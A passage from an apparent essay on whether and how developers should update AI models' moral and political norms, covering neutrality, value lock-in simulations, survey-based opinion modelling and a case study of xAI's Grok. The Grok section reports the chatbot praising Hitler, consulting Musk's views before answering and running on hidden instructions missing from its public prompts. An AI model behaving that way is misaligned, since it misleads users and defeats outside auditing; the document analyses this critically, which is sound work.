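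An update to a contested norm can meet the standards of aim and justification but fail the standard of effect. Suppose a developer discovers that almost none of its raters are over 65 and recruits older ones. The developer does not intend to favour anyone's morality, and its reason, that raters should resemble users, does not depend on who is right about abortion or assisted dying. The update still fails the standard of effect if it moves the model's answers towards older people's views.

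A developer can also be neutral in aim but not in justification. If it updates a model to approve of assisted dying because the world is moving that way, it may sincerely believe it is only keeping up, but Archbishop Moth has no cause to accept that reason. A developer can achieve neutrality of effect only in unusual cases, such as the model that endorses same-sex marriage 99 per cent of the time.

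Lowry (2011), in *Perfectionism for Neutralists*, considers neutrality of justification more plausible than neutrality of effect, and notes that most prominent defenders of liberal neutrality describe their position as neutrality of justification. But Lowry also reports an objection by Michael Pendlebury, who doubts that the two are so easy to separate. If a policy disadvantages a group, its members may reasonably give less weight to the neutral reason for the policy. For example, a company might change its raters so that they resemble its users, and the model might then become less sympathetic to a religious user's views. She could agree that raters should resemble users and still think the company gave her loss too little weight.

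A perfectionist company could set neutrality aside and update its model towards whatever norms it thought best. This would settle fewer disputes than it seems to, because a perfectionist can hold that some goods are roughly equal in value or impossible to compare, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains. Where two groups rank such goods differently, even a perfectionist has no reason to move the model towards either group's ranking.

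### Six ways to update a norm

Developers can change a model's norms at several stages, and the choice between groups comes at a different point in each.

| Way of updating | Where someone chooses between groups |
|---|---|
| Train on newer text | Selecting sources and deciding how much each should count |
| Use new raters | Recruiting the raters and combining their ratings |
| Rewrite the rulebook | Wording the rules and examples, and deciding which norms are contested |
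| Edit the model directly | Writing the replacement answer |
| Look up current sources | Deciding which sources to search and trust |
| Adapt to the user | Inferring the user's views and deciding how far to follow them |

The choice between groups is easiest to see in direct editing, where engineers alter the parameters behind a particular answer. An engineer can correct a stale fact by replacing "Starmer" with "Burnham". But to change how the model completes "Helping a dying patient to end her life is", the engineer has to supply the next word, which is the disputed judgement. Training on newer text makes the choice harder to see, because no one writes an answer. But if one side has posted more since the last cutoff, the model will learn that this side's view has become more common, even if nobody has changed their mind.

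If a model adapts to each user, a Catholic and a humanist could each get an answer that suits them, but the company training it has then decided to treat people according to the group they seem to belong to. The company must also decide what the model should do when a user's views are unclear, or when the answer affects other people who disagree.

Researchers have worked much more on updating facts than on updating norms. In *Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2024) surveyed update methods and matched them to kinds of information. They listed document lookup and direct editing as suitable for facts. For values and preferences, they listed only continual learning, or further training, at the stage where developers tune models to human preferences. They compared updating values to editing a model or making it unlearn something, but reported that nobody had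 yet explored those techniques in preference learning.

A year later, Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, still described using editing and continual learning to handle changing norms as underexplored. Their example is remote work, which many industries once considered unprofessional and now accept. This is an easy case because opinion in those industries has largely moved in one direction. They add that even factual updates remain difficult.

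Changing a model's norms in general may be easier than changing only one of them. The models that Dierking and colleagues trained also shifted in the same direction on topics left out of training. A company that tried to update a model on assisted dying alone might therefore also change its answers about abortion or obedience to parents, and would have to test for that.

### Three possible escapes

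A developer might try to avoid taking sides by updating a model only where all the groups have moved in the same direction. For example, support for same-sex marriage rose equally among white evangelical Protestants and people with no religion up to 2019, so moving a model by that amount would have followed both groups. But the gap between them did not shrink, so the update would have preserved whatever lean the model already had. The developer would also have to follow shared movements in either direction, because updating when support rose but not when it fell would favor one side.

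Another possibility is to update only the model's claims about norms, for instance by replacing an old survey figure with a new one. This avoids taking a side on the norm but leaves the model's own norms unchanged. If a user asks for advice, the model still has to recommend something, give the case for each side or decline.

A company could also follow a fair procedure. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes one attempt, Collective Constitutional AI, which drew a model's principles from public deliberation. The resulting model was less biased on nine social dimensions and did as well as before on standard tests. Stańczak and colleagues also favour wider participation. They see the gaps in any company's instructions as a chance for the people affected to help decide what models should aim for.

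Participants who lose a fair vote have a reason to accept the result that they would not have if staff had imposed it. British campaigners for assisted dying accept Parliament's authority over the law in this way. The result still favours one group, so a procedure can provide neutrality of aim and perhaps of justification, but it cannot guarantee neutrality of effect. Someone also has to decide who takes part, which answers they compare and when to ask again. As the Borda count showed, adding an answer that everyone ranks below the balanced one can change the winner. A person who believes that assisting a death is killing will not think a vote could make it right, and the vote could at most give a company permission to have its product say that it is right.

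### Does leaving the model alone take a side?

A company that declines to update its model for fear of taking a side arguably still takes one, because the model goes on expressing the norms of whoever was dominant in its training text and among its raters. Tomašev and colleagues make the related point that preference tuning fits a model to a snapshot of people's preferences, which stays fixed while the model is in use. Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned of this danger, which they called "value-lock".

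The counter-argument is right about effects, because a model that millions of people consult influences them whether or not its maker has changed it recently. But the dominant group need not be the older or more traditional one. The tuned OpenAI model that Santurkar and colleagues tested in 2023 matched liberals best. *AI's Political Architecture* describes a study with the political scientists Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, in which Americans judged the answers of major models released by late summer 2025. Even Democrats thought almost all the models leaned left on contentious political questions. If those judgments were accurate, the counter-argument would support moving the models to the right, which most people who worry about value-lock probably don't intend.

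People often judge causing harm more severely than failing to prevent it. This distinction does little to excuse a company whose model leans toward one side, because the company chose the text and the raters that produced the lean. It may not have intended the lean at first, but once it has measured it, it needs a reason to keep it. Some possible reasons are neutral. For example, users may depend on consistent answers, or the company may have found no procedure for changing them that both sides would accept.

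If a company sides with somebody whether it updates the model or leaves it alone, then taking a side is no reason against updating it. The company has to compare the reasons for each course, which neutrality of justification requires anyway.

### Following norms that keep moving

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built a mathematical model of people whose values change while they use personal AI assistants. Each person belongs to a group. The values that would serve person i best at time t, given present social conditions, form a target:

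E_i(t) = [E_global(t), E_local,g(t)]

The global part is the same for everyone, and the local part depends on the person's group, g. In the standard simulation, 1,000 people have values on 60 dimensions, 40 of them global and 20 local. Each assistant keeps a record, M, of its user's values, V, and updates it at every step:

M_i(t+1) = (1 − λ)M_i(t) + λV_i(t)

The learning rate λ is the fraction of the gap between the record and the user's present values that the assistant closes at each step. Users' values also move a little at random, as well as towards their neighbours' values, their own target and, with strength α, their assistant's record. Since the record is an average of the user's past values, this last pull slows change in the user's values.

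If the target moves by v at each step, the person trails it by v(α + λ)/(λw), where w is how strongly people learn from their surroundings. With the standard settings (α and λ at 0.1, w at 0.05), the person is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 without the assistant's influence.

The researchers call the worst outcome "value lock-in". In one simulation, they made a large, sudden change to the target. People whose assistants had a weak influence (α = 0.1) caught up quickly, but those whose assistants had a strong influence (α = 0.5) were still far from the new target when the run ended. This second group also kept using their assistants heavily, because an assistant with an outdated record suits a user whose values are equally outdated. Raising the learning rate made recovery much faster.

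"Lock-in" slightly overstates this result. The paper also proves that the effect of a single shock always fades in the basic model. With the other settings at their standard values, the remaining gap eventually halves about every 32 steps under weak influence and every 89 under strong influence. The simulation ended 120 steps after the shock, so a longer run would have shown people still moving towards the target.

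These experiments use only simulated people, and in the equations, moving towards the target counts as good. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that they do not distinguish useful change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights, from which attachment to older values might protect people. When a norm is contested, groups disagree about which changes are useful and which are harmful. The proposed remedy, "adaptive alignment", weakens an assistant's pull when its user is far from the target. To build it, a developer would first have to measure the target, and so decide which group's norms a user should move towards.

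The assistant's update rule also shows how far any such learner falls behind. Call its learning rate r, and suppose that the thing it follows moves by v between updates. If the gap just before an update is g, the update leaves (1 − r)g, and the target then moves on by v. The next gap is therefore (1 − r)g + v. The gap stops changing when g = (1 − r)g + v, which gives:

g = v/r

Faster updating helps when everyone is moving the same way. Between 1996 and 2022, national support for same-sex marriage rose by about 1.7 points a year in Gallup's polls. A model that closed half the gap between its estimate and current opinion every year would have trailed by about 3.4 points, while one that closed a tenth would have trailed by about 17 points.

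Updating does not help when groups move apart. If two groups of equal size start with 60 and 40 per cent support for a norm, and each moves one point a year away from the other, their pooled support stays at 50 per cent. A learner that starts at 50 per cent and follows their pooled views therefore does not change.

| Year | Group A | Group B | Pooled average | Learner's distance from each group |
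|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| 10 | 70% | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| 20 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 30 points |

The average does not change, so v is zero and the lag v/r is zero at any learning rate. The learner always matches the average, but it gets further from both groups every year. Even retraining it every night would not bring it closer to either. Fifty per cent is still the correct figure for a model meant to reproduce the views of the whole society, but it doesn't indicate what either group now thinks.

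If the learner kept a separate record for each group and closed half of each gap every year, it would trail each group by only two points. The developer would then have two current answers and have to choose who gets which.

Placing a model halfway between the groups favours neither, but it can still move both towards a position that neither started with. Tomašev and colleagues considered two groups whose targets stay fixed at +1 and −1, and added a set of values written by the developer at zero. The developer's values pull every assistant's record towards zero, and the assistants then pull their users the same way. With the standard settings, no influence between neighbours, and an equally strong pull on the record from the developer's values and the user's, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5.

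### Grok

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, is the clearest public case of a company repeatedly updating a model's politics. xAI made many of the changes to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that in February 2025 an instruction briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI.

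*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI updated its public instructions to tell Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. The instructions required such claims to be well substantiated, but also told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Some users complained of a shift to the right, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Within days Grok was praising Adolf Hitler. After apologising, xAI told Grok to avoid simply repeating consensus views and to rely on its own "knowledge and values", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*. A model's values come from its training text and tuning, so that instruction leaves the choice of norms to whoever was dominant in them.

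The New York Times measured the effect of these changes. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the successive system prompts of May to July 2025. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the main finding that by 11 July the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. Answers to about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, had moved to the left.

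So Grok moved away from Musk's side on many of the contested norms in the test, although he had complained that it was too "woke". There were exceptions, such as the number of genders, where Grok's answer changed from "potentially infinite" on 8 July to a firm two on 11 July. Still, the results suggest that a company trying to side with one group can end up helping another on some questions. A version for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

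A defender of xAI could say that it was correcting a left-wing lean. The study that Westwood and Grimmer worked on found that Americans judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models. This is compatible with the Times's findings, since Grok could have moved right and still been to the left of its rivals, or the two tests may have used different versions. Correcting a lean that people of all parties perceive is a neutral justification, but it does not cover every change. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, as WUSF (2025) reported. Low birth rates are one of Musk's long-standing concerns, and evidence that Grok generally leaned left would not show that they were the right answer.

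Instructing a model to consider all sides did not guarantee that its answers would be even-handed. The prompt for Grok 4, released in July 2025, included an instruction to look for sources "representing all parties" on contentious topics, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. But users found that it sometimes searched X for Musk's opinion before answering. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, quotes xAI's explanation that when asked what it thought, the model looked for what Musk or the company had said. xAI added a line telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis.

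In March 2026, Musk and xAI promoted a new version, Grok 4.20, as the only "non-woke" chatbot (Miller, 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*). That advertisement is hard to reconcile with a neutral aim, unless the company believes that rival models are biased and that "non-woke" means neutral.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared how Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 discussed abortion, using conversations collected in February and July respectively. Grok 3 took a position in no more than 8 per cent of its answers to the first test question. Grok 4.3 did so for 34 per cent of strongly liberal users. The newer version still adjusted its position to suit conservative users, but it no longer did so for liberals. The audit cannot show why Grok's behaviour changed, so the change may not have been deliberate.

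Looking up current sources can also introduce a political lean. In October 2026, researchers at the design studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the American midterm elections and told it to name one candidate. It chose the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 per cent of answers and posts on X in 41 per cent, alongside non-partisan sites. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases without web access, which suggests that the search tool accounted for much of the difference. However, 30 cases is a small number, and a forced choice between candidates is not a test of moral norms.

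Outsiders have trouble checking such changes. The company keeps a public collection of Grok's prompts, but in July 2025 it blamed the antisemitic posts partly on a line that Willison found had never appeared there. The Convovo researchers noticed additional hidden instructions in some of Grok's requests. *Don't Change My View* (2025) offers a partial remedy, a method for detecting ideological shifts caused by a change of instructions. The method appeared to work when tested on Grok 4's published prompt and a copy rewritten to favour a conservative Christian outlook, although this was only one pair of prompts. Such a comparison also needs answers from before the change. Grok 3 is no longer available, so anyone who wants to know how it answered questions about abortion has to rely on conversations that somebody happened to save.

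## Can a model report accurately how views are distributed?

If every answer to a contested question brings a model closer to some groups than to others, a developer might prefer the model to report what people think. A figure such as Ipsos's 68 per cent support for assisted dying is a claim about a norm, and anyone can check it against the survey. Whether or not such a report is neutral, it first has to be accurate. Researchers asked models for such figures in two tests published in 2026, and even the better average errors were 14 percentage points.

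### Three aims for a model

In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways for a model to reflect disagreement, and Sorensen's *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025) builds on them. Overton pluralism takes its name from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public treats as acceptable, and means covering the range of reasonable views. Steerable pluralism means adopting a stated view on request. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a named population gives it. Suppose British users ask whether the law should let doctors help terminally ill adults to die:

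| Aim | What the model does | What a test checks |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out the case for legalisation, the worry about vulnerable patients and the objection in principle, all in one answer | Whether the answer covers the views people hold |
| Steerable | Argues that assisting a death is wrong in principle when a user requests a Catholic view | Whether the answer is faithful to that view |
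| Distributional | Supports legalisation in 68 per cent of conversations, and opposes it or gives no view in the rest | Whether the frequencies match a survey |

A test of Overton pluralism needs two scores, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) explain in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. Coverage is the share of people's views that the model presents, and validity is the share of the views it presents that people hold. If people hold four views, and the model presents three of them plus one that nobody holds, it scores three-quarters on both. Without the validity score, a model could do well by listing every position it can generate.

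A distribution report differs from all three. People often confuse telling a user that 68 per cent of British adults support legalisation with supporting legalisation in 68 per cent of conversations. Everyone who asks for a report gets the same figure and can look up the survey. Under distributional pluralism, each user gets a single view, partly by chance, and only someone who can read thousands of conversations will see the shares. A patient who wants to know where the public stands needs the report, while a researcher who wants a model to stand in for survey respondents needs it to express each view as often as people do, which Russo and colleagues also sought for their Reddit dilemmas.

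### Measuring the distance from a population

The usual measure of error is total variation distance. For each possible answer y, take the difference between the model's share and the population's share, ignore the sign, add up the differences and halve the total:

distance = ½ × sum over y of |P_model(y) − P_people(y)|

The result is 0 when the two distributions match and 1 when they don't overlap at all. On a yes-or-no question, it is the difference between the predicted and actual shares of people who answer yes. Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which people split 70, 20 and 10 per cent across three answers and a model predicts 70, 30 and 0. The distance is only 0.1, even though the model has left out a view that one person in ten holds.

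Many surveys use ordered answers, such as "very likely" to "very unlikely". If everyone chose "very likely", a model that predicted "somewhat likely" would be less wrong than one that predicted "very unlikely", but total variation distance would be 1 in both cases. Researchers therefore also use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far along the scale the model's shares would have to move to match the survey. Santurkar and colleagues based their scores for OpenAI's models on this measure.

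Both measures need a reference population, and the choice can hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size that disagree, and a model that attributes each group's view to the other:

| Share who favour the option | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Error | 60 points | 60 points | 0 |

The model's figure for the whole population is exactly right, but its figure for each group is off by 60 points. These numbers are invented, but contested norms are the kind of question where this could happen. A test that checked only Pew's national figure for abortion would pass a model that had swapped the Republican and Democratic figures.

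Researchers often leave the reference population unclear. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralism in models and related subjects, and found only 29 that both pursued one of the three aims and measured success against the views of an actual population. Some of the other 41 dealt with online communities, professional roles or invented characters, and the reviewers do not count their exclusion as a fault. The reviewers also chose the 70 works themselves, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. Still, if a developer says a model represents "diverse views" without saying whose, nobody can show the claim is false. None of the 29 studies tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or social group.

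### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three ways of getting a distribution out of a model. They could ask it to state percentages, have it write out a series of 30 answers as if from 30 people, or read off the probabilities it gave to each answer as the next word. Their questions came from Pew surveys of Americans, from international surveys, and from a new survey in which 346 people said how likely they were to read various books. The models had to answer for particular groups, such as Democrats or women. These are the average total variation distances for three of the five models:

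| Method | GPT-4 | Anthropic's Opus | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating percentages | 0.229 | 0.226 | 0.244 |
| Writing out 30 answers | 0.278 | 0.325 | 0.328 |
| Next-word probabilities | 0.550 | no figure | 0.495 |

The next-word probabilities were less accurate than giving every option an equal share, which would have scored 0.363. Every model was most accurate when it stated percentages. The comparison is slightly unfair to the written series, because 30 answers are a small sample. Even 30 draws from the true distribution would have been 0.115 away from it.

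A simpler experiment suggests that missing information about people's opinions is only part of the problem, because a model can contain the right distribution and still fail to answer in those proportions. Meister and colleagues told a model how often a biased coin came up heads and asked it to simulate a flip. Its next-word probabilities were far from the figure they gave it, although it could state the right percentage and write out a plausible series of flips.

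The figures in the top row matter most for a distribution report, and they are not very good. An error of 0.23 on a yes-or-no question would turn a true 60 per cent into 37 or 83. Most of the test questions had more than two options, which spreads the error out, but on a contested norm a miss of that size can easily turn a majority into a minority. Meister and colleagues also asked people to guess the distributions for the American questions and the books. People's error was 0.250 and GPT-4's was 0.204. GPT-4's lower error is only weak evidence of accuracy, since Americans are known to be bad at guessing what their political opponents think.

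Later results are mixed. Grief-Albert and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate how the whole public and six groups would answer their 59 economic questions, and its average distance from the real answers was 0.142. Giving every answer an equal share would have scored 0.271. The tuned version of a small open model, Olmo 3 7B, did slightly worse than that at 0.285, while a larger related model scored 0.185. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on questions from the same three sources that Meister and colleagues used. The percentages these models stated were off by 28.8 points on average. Newer models are evidently not always accurate, and the size of the error depends heavily on the model and the questions.

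Liu and colleagues also compared the view that models said was most common in a group with the answer they gave when told to respond as a member of that group. For three open models, the two differed on 37 per cent of World Values Survey questions. So a user who asks what most Egyptians think, and then asks the model to reply as a typical Egyptian, could easily get two different answers.

Models seem to contain more accurate information about opinions than their answers show. Jahanparast, Hong and Chang, in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, estimated the opinions of 22 demographic groups from models' internal activity instead of their output. The estimates matched people's answers 52 to 66 per cent better than the output did. A model processes text in a series of layers, and the information about opinions emerged in the middle ones. Much of it was lost at the final step,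 which converts internal activity into probabilities for words. The researchers also found internal features tied to particular groups, and they could move the model's answers towards or away from a group by altering its feature. They compared their estimates with next-word output, the method that did worst for Meister and colleagues, so the advantage over stated percentages may well be smaller. The technique also needs access to a model's inner workings, which users of commercial assistants don't have.

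### Training on survey results

A developer could instead train a model on surveys. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, used 3,229 Pew survey questions and the answers that 22 groups of Americans gave to each. They trained four base models to give each answer a probability closer to the share of the group that had chosen it. They then tested the models on about 500 questions from Pew surveys left out of the training, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

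Training reduced the Wasserstein distance for the largest model, Llama 3 70B, from 0.138 to 0.094 on the Pew questions and from 0.160 to 0.096 on the General Social Survey questions. No model could reach zero, because surveys have sampling error. When the researchers drew new samples from the real respondents, the samples differed from the full survey by about 0.03. Training removed roughly 40 per cent of the error above that level on the Pew questions and half of it on the General Social Survey.

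In the smallest model, the gains were also similar across all 22 groups and across age groups, although the training data contained no figures by age. This is encouraging for estimating the views of groups that a survey did not report separately. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) likewise found that training on survey distributions improved predictions for a Pew survey the models had not seen. But more data brings diminishing returns. Suh and colleagues estimate that one of their smaller models would need 25 times as much survey data to reach a distance of 0.07.

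Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, looked more closely at what carries over to new questions. Jo trained a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 70 per cent of about 1,500 Pew questions. Training reduced the average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on questions the model had not seen, so the model had done more than memorise answers.

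Part of this improvement was probably shallow. Jo also flattened the untrained model's probabilities by the same amount for every question. This reduced the distance to 0.17, achieving more than half of the improvement that training achieved on new questions. Jo used real survey results to choose the amount, but flattening never changes the order in which a model ranks the answers, so it cannot correct a model that ranks the wrong view first. A model whose answers are far too one-sided will score better on these tests if anything makes it less confident.

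Training on one topic nearly always improved predictions on others, especially related ones. Training on questions about politics or COVID, for example, improved predictions about trust in institutions. But training on the Pew questions also lowered the model's score on a standard test of general knowledge. Jo trained another copy on *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess the most popular answers to a survey, and this copy began to tell jokes without punchlines. Larger models may have fewer of these side effects, but a company would have to check what else had changed before releasing a model trained this way.

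### Too little variety and too much difference

For *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT play respondents from the American National Election Study and rate social groups on a scale from 0 to 100. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but individual ratings varied too little between simulated respondents and exaggerated the hostility between the parties. The same instructions produced different results three months later.

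Researchers have since found both faults in newer models. The tuned models that Grief-Albert and colleagues tested exaggerated the differences between groups. Their replies were also 8 to 14 times as similar to one another, measured by shared pairs of words, as those of the untuned versions, and making the tuned models' choice of words more random did not solve the problem. When Meister and colleagues had models play Democrats, the simulated Democrats answered that they were "very likely" to read a given book 25 per cent of the time, while real Democrats did so 12 per cent of the time. Showing the models a few real survey results considerably reduced this stereotyping. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large American election survey and reported that results were weak for subgroups and severely sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

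When models state percentages, they spread views slightly too evenly, at least in the tests by Liu and colleagues, whereas their own answers are not spread evenly enough. The tests scored how evenly answers to the World Values Survey were spread, with higher scores for a more even spread. People scored 0.77, the models' own answers scored between 0.17 and 0.51, and the percentages they stated scored between 0.83 and 0.87.

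This kind of hedging can produce a good score even for a group the model has learned little about. When OLMo 3.1 32B was not told to represent any country, the percentages it gave matched Mongolians' answers more closely than those of all but one of 66 countries and regions, although it was trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly over the options. A good average score may therefore be weak evidence that a model is accurate about a norm on which a group nearly agrees, such as same-sex marriage among Democrats.

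Liu and colleagues propose blending the two distributions. The blend agreed with the model's own most likely answer 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 71.6 per cent for the stated percentages, but it was further from real opinion, at 33.8 points rather than 28.8. The blend may suit a researcher who wants to describe how a model behaves, but a user who wants to know what people think would be better off with the stated percentages alone.

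### Old figures and current surveys

Even a model that had learned every survey perfectly could report opinion from the wrong year. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared models whose training text ran to 2024 or 2025 with a survey from 2019, and they could not tell whether the models represented one period or a blend of several. Some of the error they measured might come from models that described 2025 opinion correctly. Opinion on contested norms can change a lot between years. For instance, years of articles about record support for same-sex marriage would push a model towards Gallup's 2022 figure for Republicans, which is 18 points above the 2026 figure. Suh and colleagues also leave changing opinion as an open problem for their method.

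If a good, recent survey exists, there is little reason to let a model estimate from memory instead of looking up the results. A random sample the size of Ipsos's, with 1,133 people, has a margin of error of about three points, while Claude Opus 4.6's estimates were off by 14 points on average.

There is little evidence on how well models do this. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used a public dataset of answers that Cen and other researchers had collected from models almost daily during the 2024 American presidential campaign. The models had to predict what share of voters would view each candidate favourably. All nine that gave usable answers overestimated Kamala Harris's rating. The median prediction was about 60 per cent, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o's was above 80. Errors for Donald Trump were smaller. Versions with internet access were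 not consistently more accurate than those without.

This result shows that a model with web access may still use the wrong figure. It is weaker evidence against looking things up than it seems, because the models date from 2024 and today's assistants search much more capably. The question also asked for a prediction of a future exit poll, whereas reporting a distribution only requires repeating existing poll results.

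A model that finds a survey also has to decide what to report from it. Gallup and PRRI give different figures for Republican support for same-sex marriage, and Ipsos and the British Social Attitudes survey give different figures for assisted dying. All four figures are accurate reports of what a pollster found. A model that gives only one of them should at least say who ran the poll, who was asked, when, and how the question was worded. If reputable polls disagree, it can give both figures. Views within small groups are harder to report, because a survey the size of Ipsos's includes too few young Catholics, for example, to produce a reliable figure.

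### Norms that nobody has polled

Most everyday norms have no polling figure to look up. Pollsters ask about abortion every year, but they may never have asked whether a host must warn guests about a camera in the living room.

A model could estimate how a group's views on a question are distributed from related questions. Most of the models that Meister and colleagues tested became more accurate when they saw a group's real answers to five similar questions. Suh and colleagues tried a similar method with other models and found little or no benefit, so a developer could not rely on it. A model could also draw on what people write online. *Artificially intelligent opinion polling* (2026) describes a method in which a language model reads social media posts and extracts survey-like data, including the writers' likely background and vote. The method was tested on the 2020 presidential election,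 which people posted about often. Few people post about cameras in living rooms, and those who do may dislike them more than most people do.

An estimate for an unpolled norm is also hard to check. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour propose quality checks that researchers can run before they pay for a survey. These checks can expose a plainly unsuitable model, but only people's answers can confirm a particular estimate. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* warns that if researchers replace human answers with generated ones, the study of opinion "loses its anchor to the people it purports to represent". Many people will not have thought about the question until somebody asks them, so there may not yet be an opinion to estimate.

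A developer can at least measure how far off a model's estimates usually are on related questions that pollsters have asked, and have the model give a range. If the typical error is 14 points and the model estimates that 55 per cent of people expect a warning about the camera, the true figure could easily be 41 or 69 per cent. The model would then have to tell the user that no survey has covered this question and that either view could be more common.

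## Is reporting the distribution of views neutral?

Suppose the figures are right. A British user asks a model whether a doctor may help a terminally ill patient to die, and the model answers that in August 2026 Ipsos found 68 per cent of adults in favour of legalisation under certain conditions. Archbishop Moth and Lauren Edwards can both accept that answer, because it is true whichever of them is right about assisted dying. The model has not recommended either view, and the user is free to disagree with the majority.

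Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales made a similar argument in an early version of the site's neutral point of view policy. He wrote that what people believe is "a matter of objective fact", which editors can easily present neutrally. For example, two editors who disagree about abortion can still agree on a description of who opposes it and why.

Accurate information about other people's views is also useful because people misjudge their opponents so badly. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 Americans talked for ten minutes about environmental policy with a chatbot playing a typical member of the other party. Afterwards, their estimates of that party's attitudes were 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale, and they felt warmer towards its members. Democrats started with larger errors and improved much more than Republicans. The chatbot spoke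 as a partisan and did not quote survey results, so the study is only indirect evidence that reporting the distribution of views has these benefits. It also suggests that accurate information may affect one side more than the other.

### Choosing whom to count

Somebody has to choose the population, the wording of the question and the groups before a model can report the distribution of views. The figures in this table come from a fictional survey of 1,000 adults on whether grown-up children should take in a parent who can no longer live alone.

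| Group (fictional survey) | People | Agree | Disagree | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 1,000 | 52% | 30% | 18% |
| Under-30s | 200 | 38% | 45% | 17% |
| Weekly worshippers | 150 | 72% | 16% | 12% |

A model could truthfully report that most adults think children have this duty, that more young adults reject it than accept it, or that nearly three-quarters of regular worshippers accept it. A 25-year-old with an ailing father would get a different impression from each. Even the top row can be correctly reported as either "only 30 per cent disagree" or "almost half do not agree".

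The result also depends on how responses are weighted. Wu and Bodhwani point out that weighting by population, weighting groups equally and looking for consensus reflect different moral priorities. In the fictional survey, 55.5 per cent of the 800 people aged 30 and over agree. Overall agreement is 52 per cent if every adult counts equally, but falls to 47 per cent, short of a majority, if the two age groups count equally.

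A developer might also give priority to the people most affected. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines legitimate stakeholders as groups whose welfare, rights or responsibilities are materially affected by a system's decision. Under that definition, a report on caring for frail parents would start with the parents and their children, and one on assisted dying would start with dying patients, disabled people and doctors. Safety rules can also alter the distribution by removing views the model may not express. Wu and Bodhwani want developers to disclose what they exclude, who decided, and whether the rule excludes the views of some populations more than others.

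The best reply is to fix the rule in advance. A developer could have the model always give the figure for all adults in the user's country, then the groups that differ most from it. For the fictional survey, this would produce the whole table, which is harder to misread than any single row. A developer who adopts such a rule before knowing whom it helps has not picked figures to suit a side. But somebody still has to judge whether to compare people by age, income or religion. And if a model searches through enough groups, some will differ by chance, since small samples are imprecise. A sample of 150 worshippers, for example, has a margin of error of about seven points.

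### What readers do with the figures

A report can leave a decision to the reader and still influence it. In the best-known field experiment on this, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007) gave households figures on electricity use in the hope of changing their behaviour. For *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, they read the meters of 290 households in San Marcos, California, then left a note on each door showing the household's use and the neighbourhood average. Half the notes also had a hand-drawn face, happy for households below the average and sad for those above it.

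Among households that received only the figures, heavy users cut their consumption by 1.22 kilowatt-hours a day over the next week, from 21.47. Light users increased theirs by 0.89, from 10.38. Learning the average seemed to move both groups towards it. Light users who also got a happy face increased their consumption by only 0.24, which was not statistically significant.

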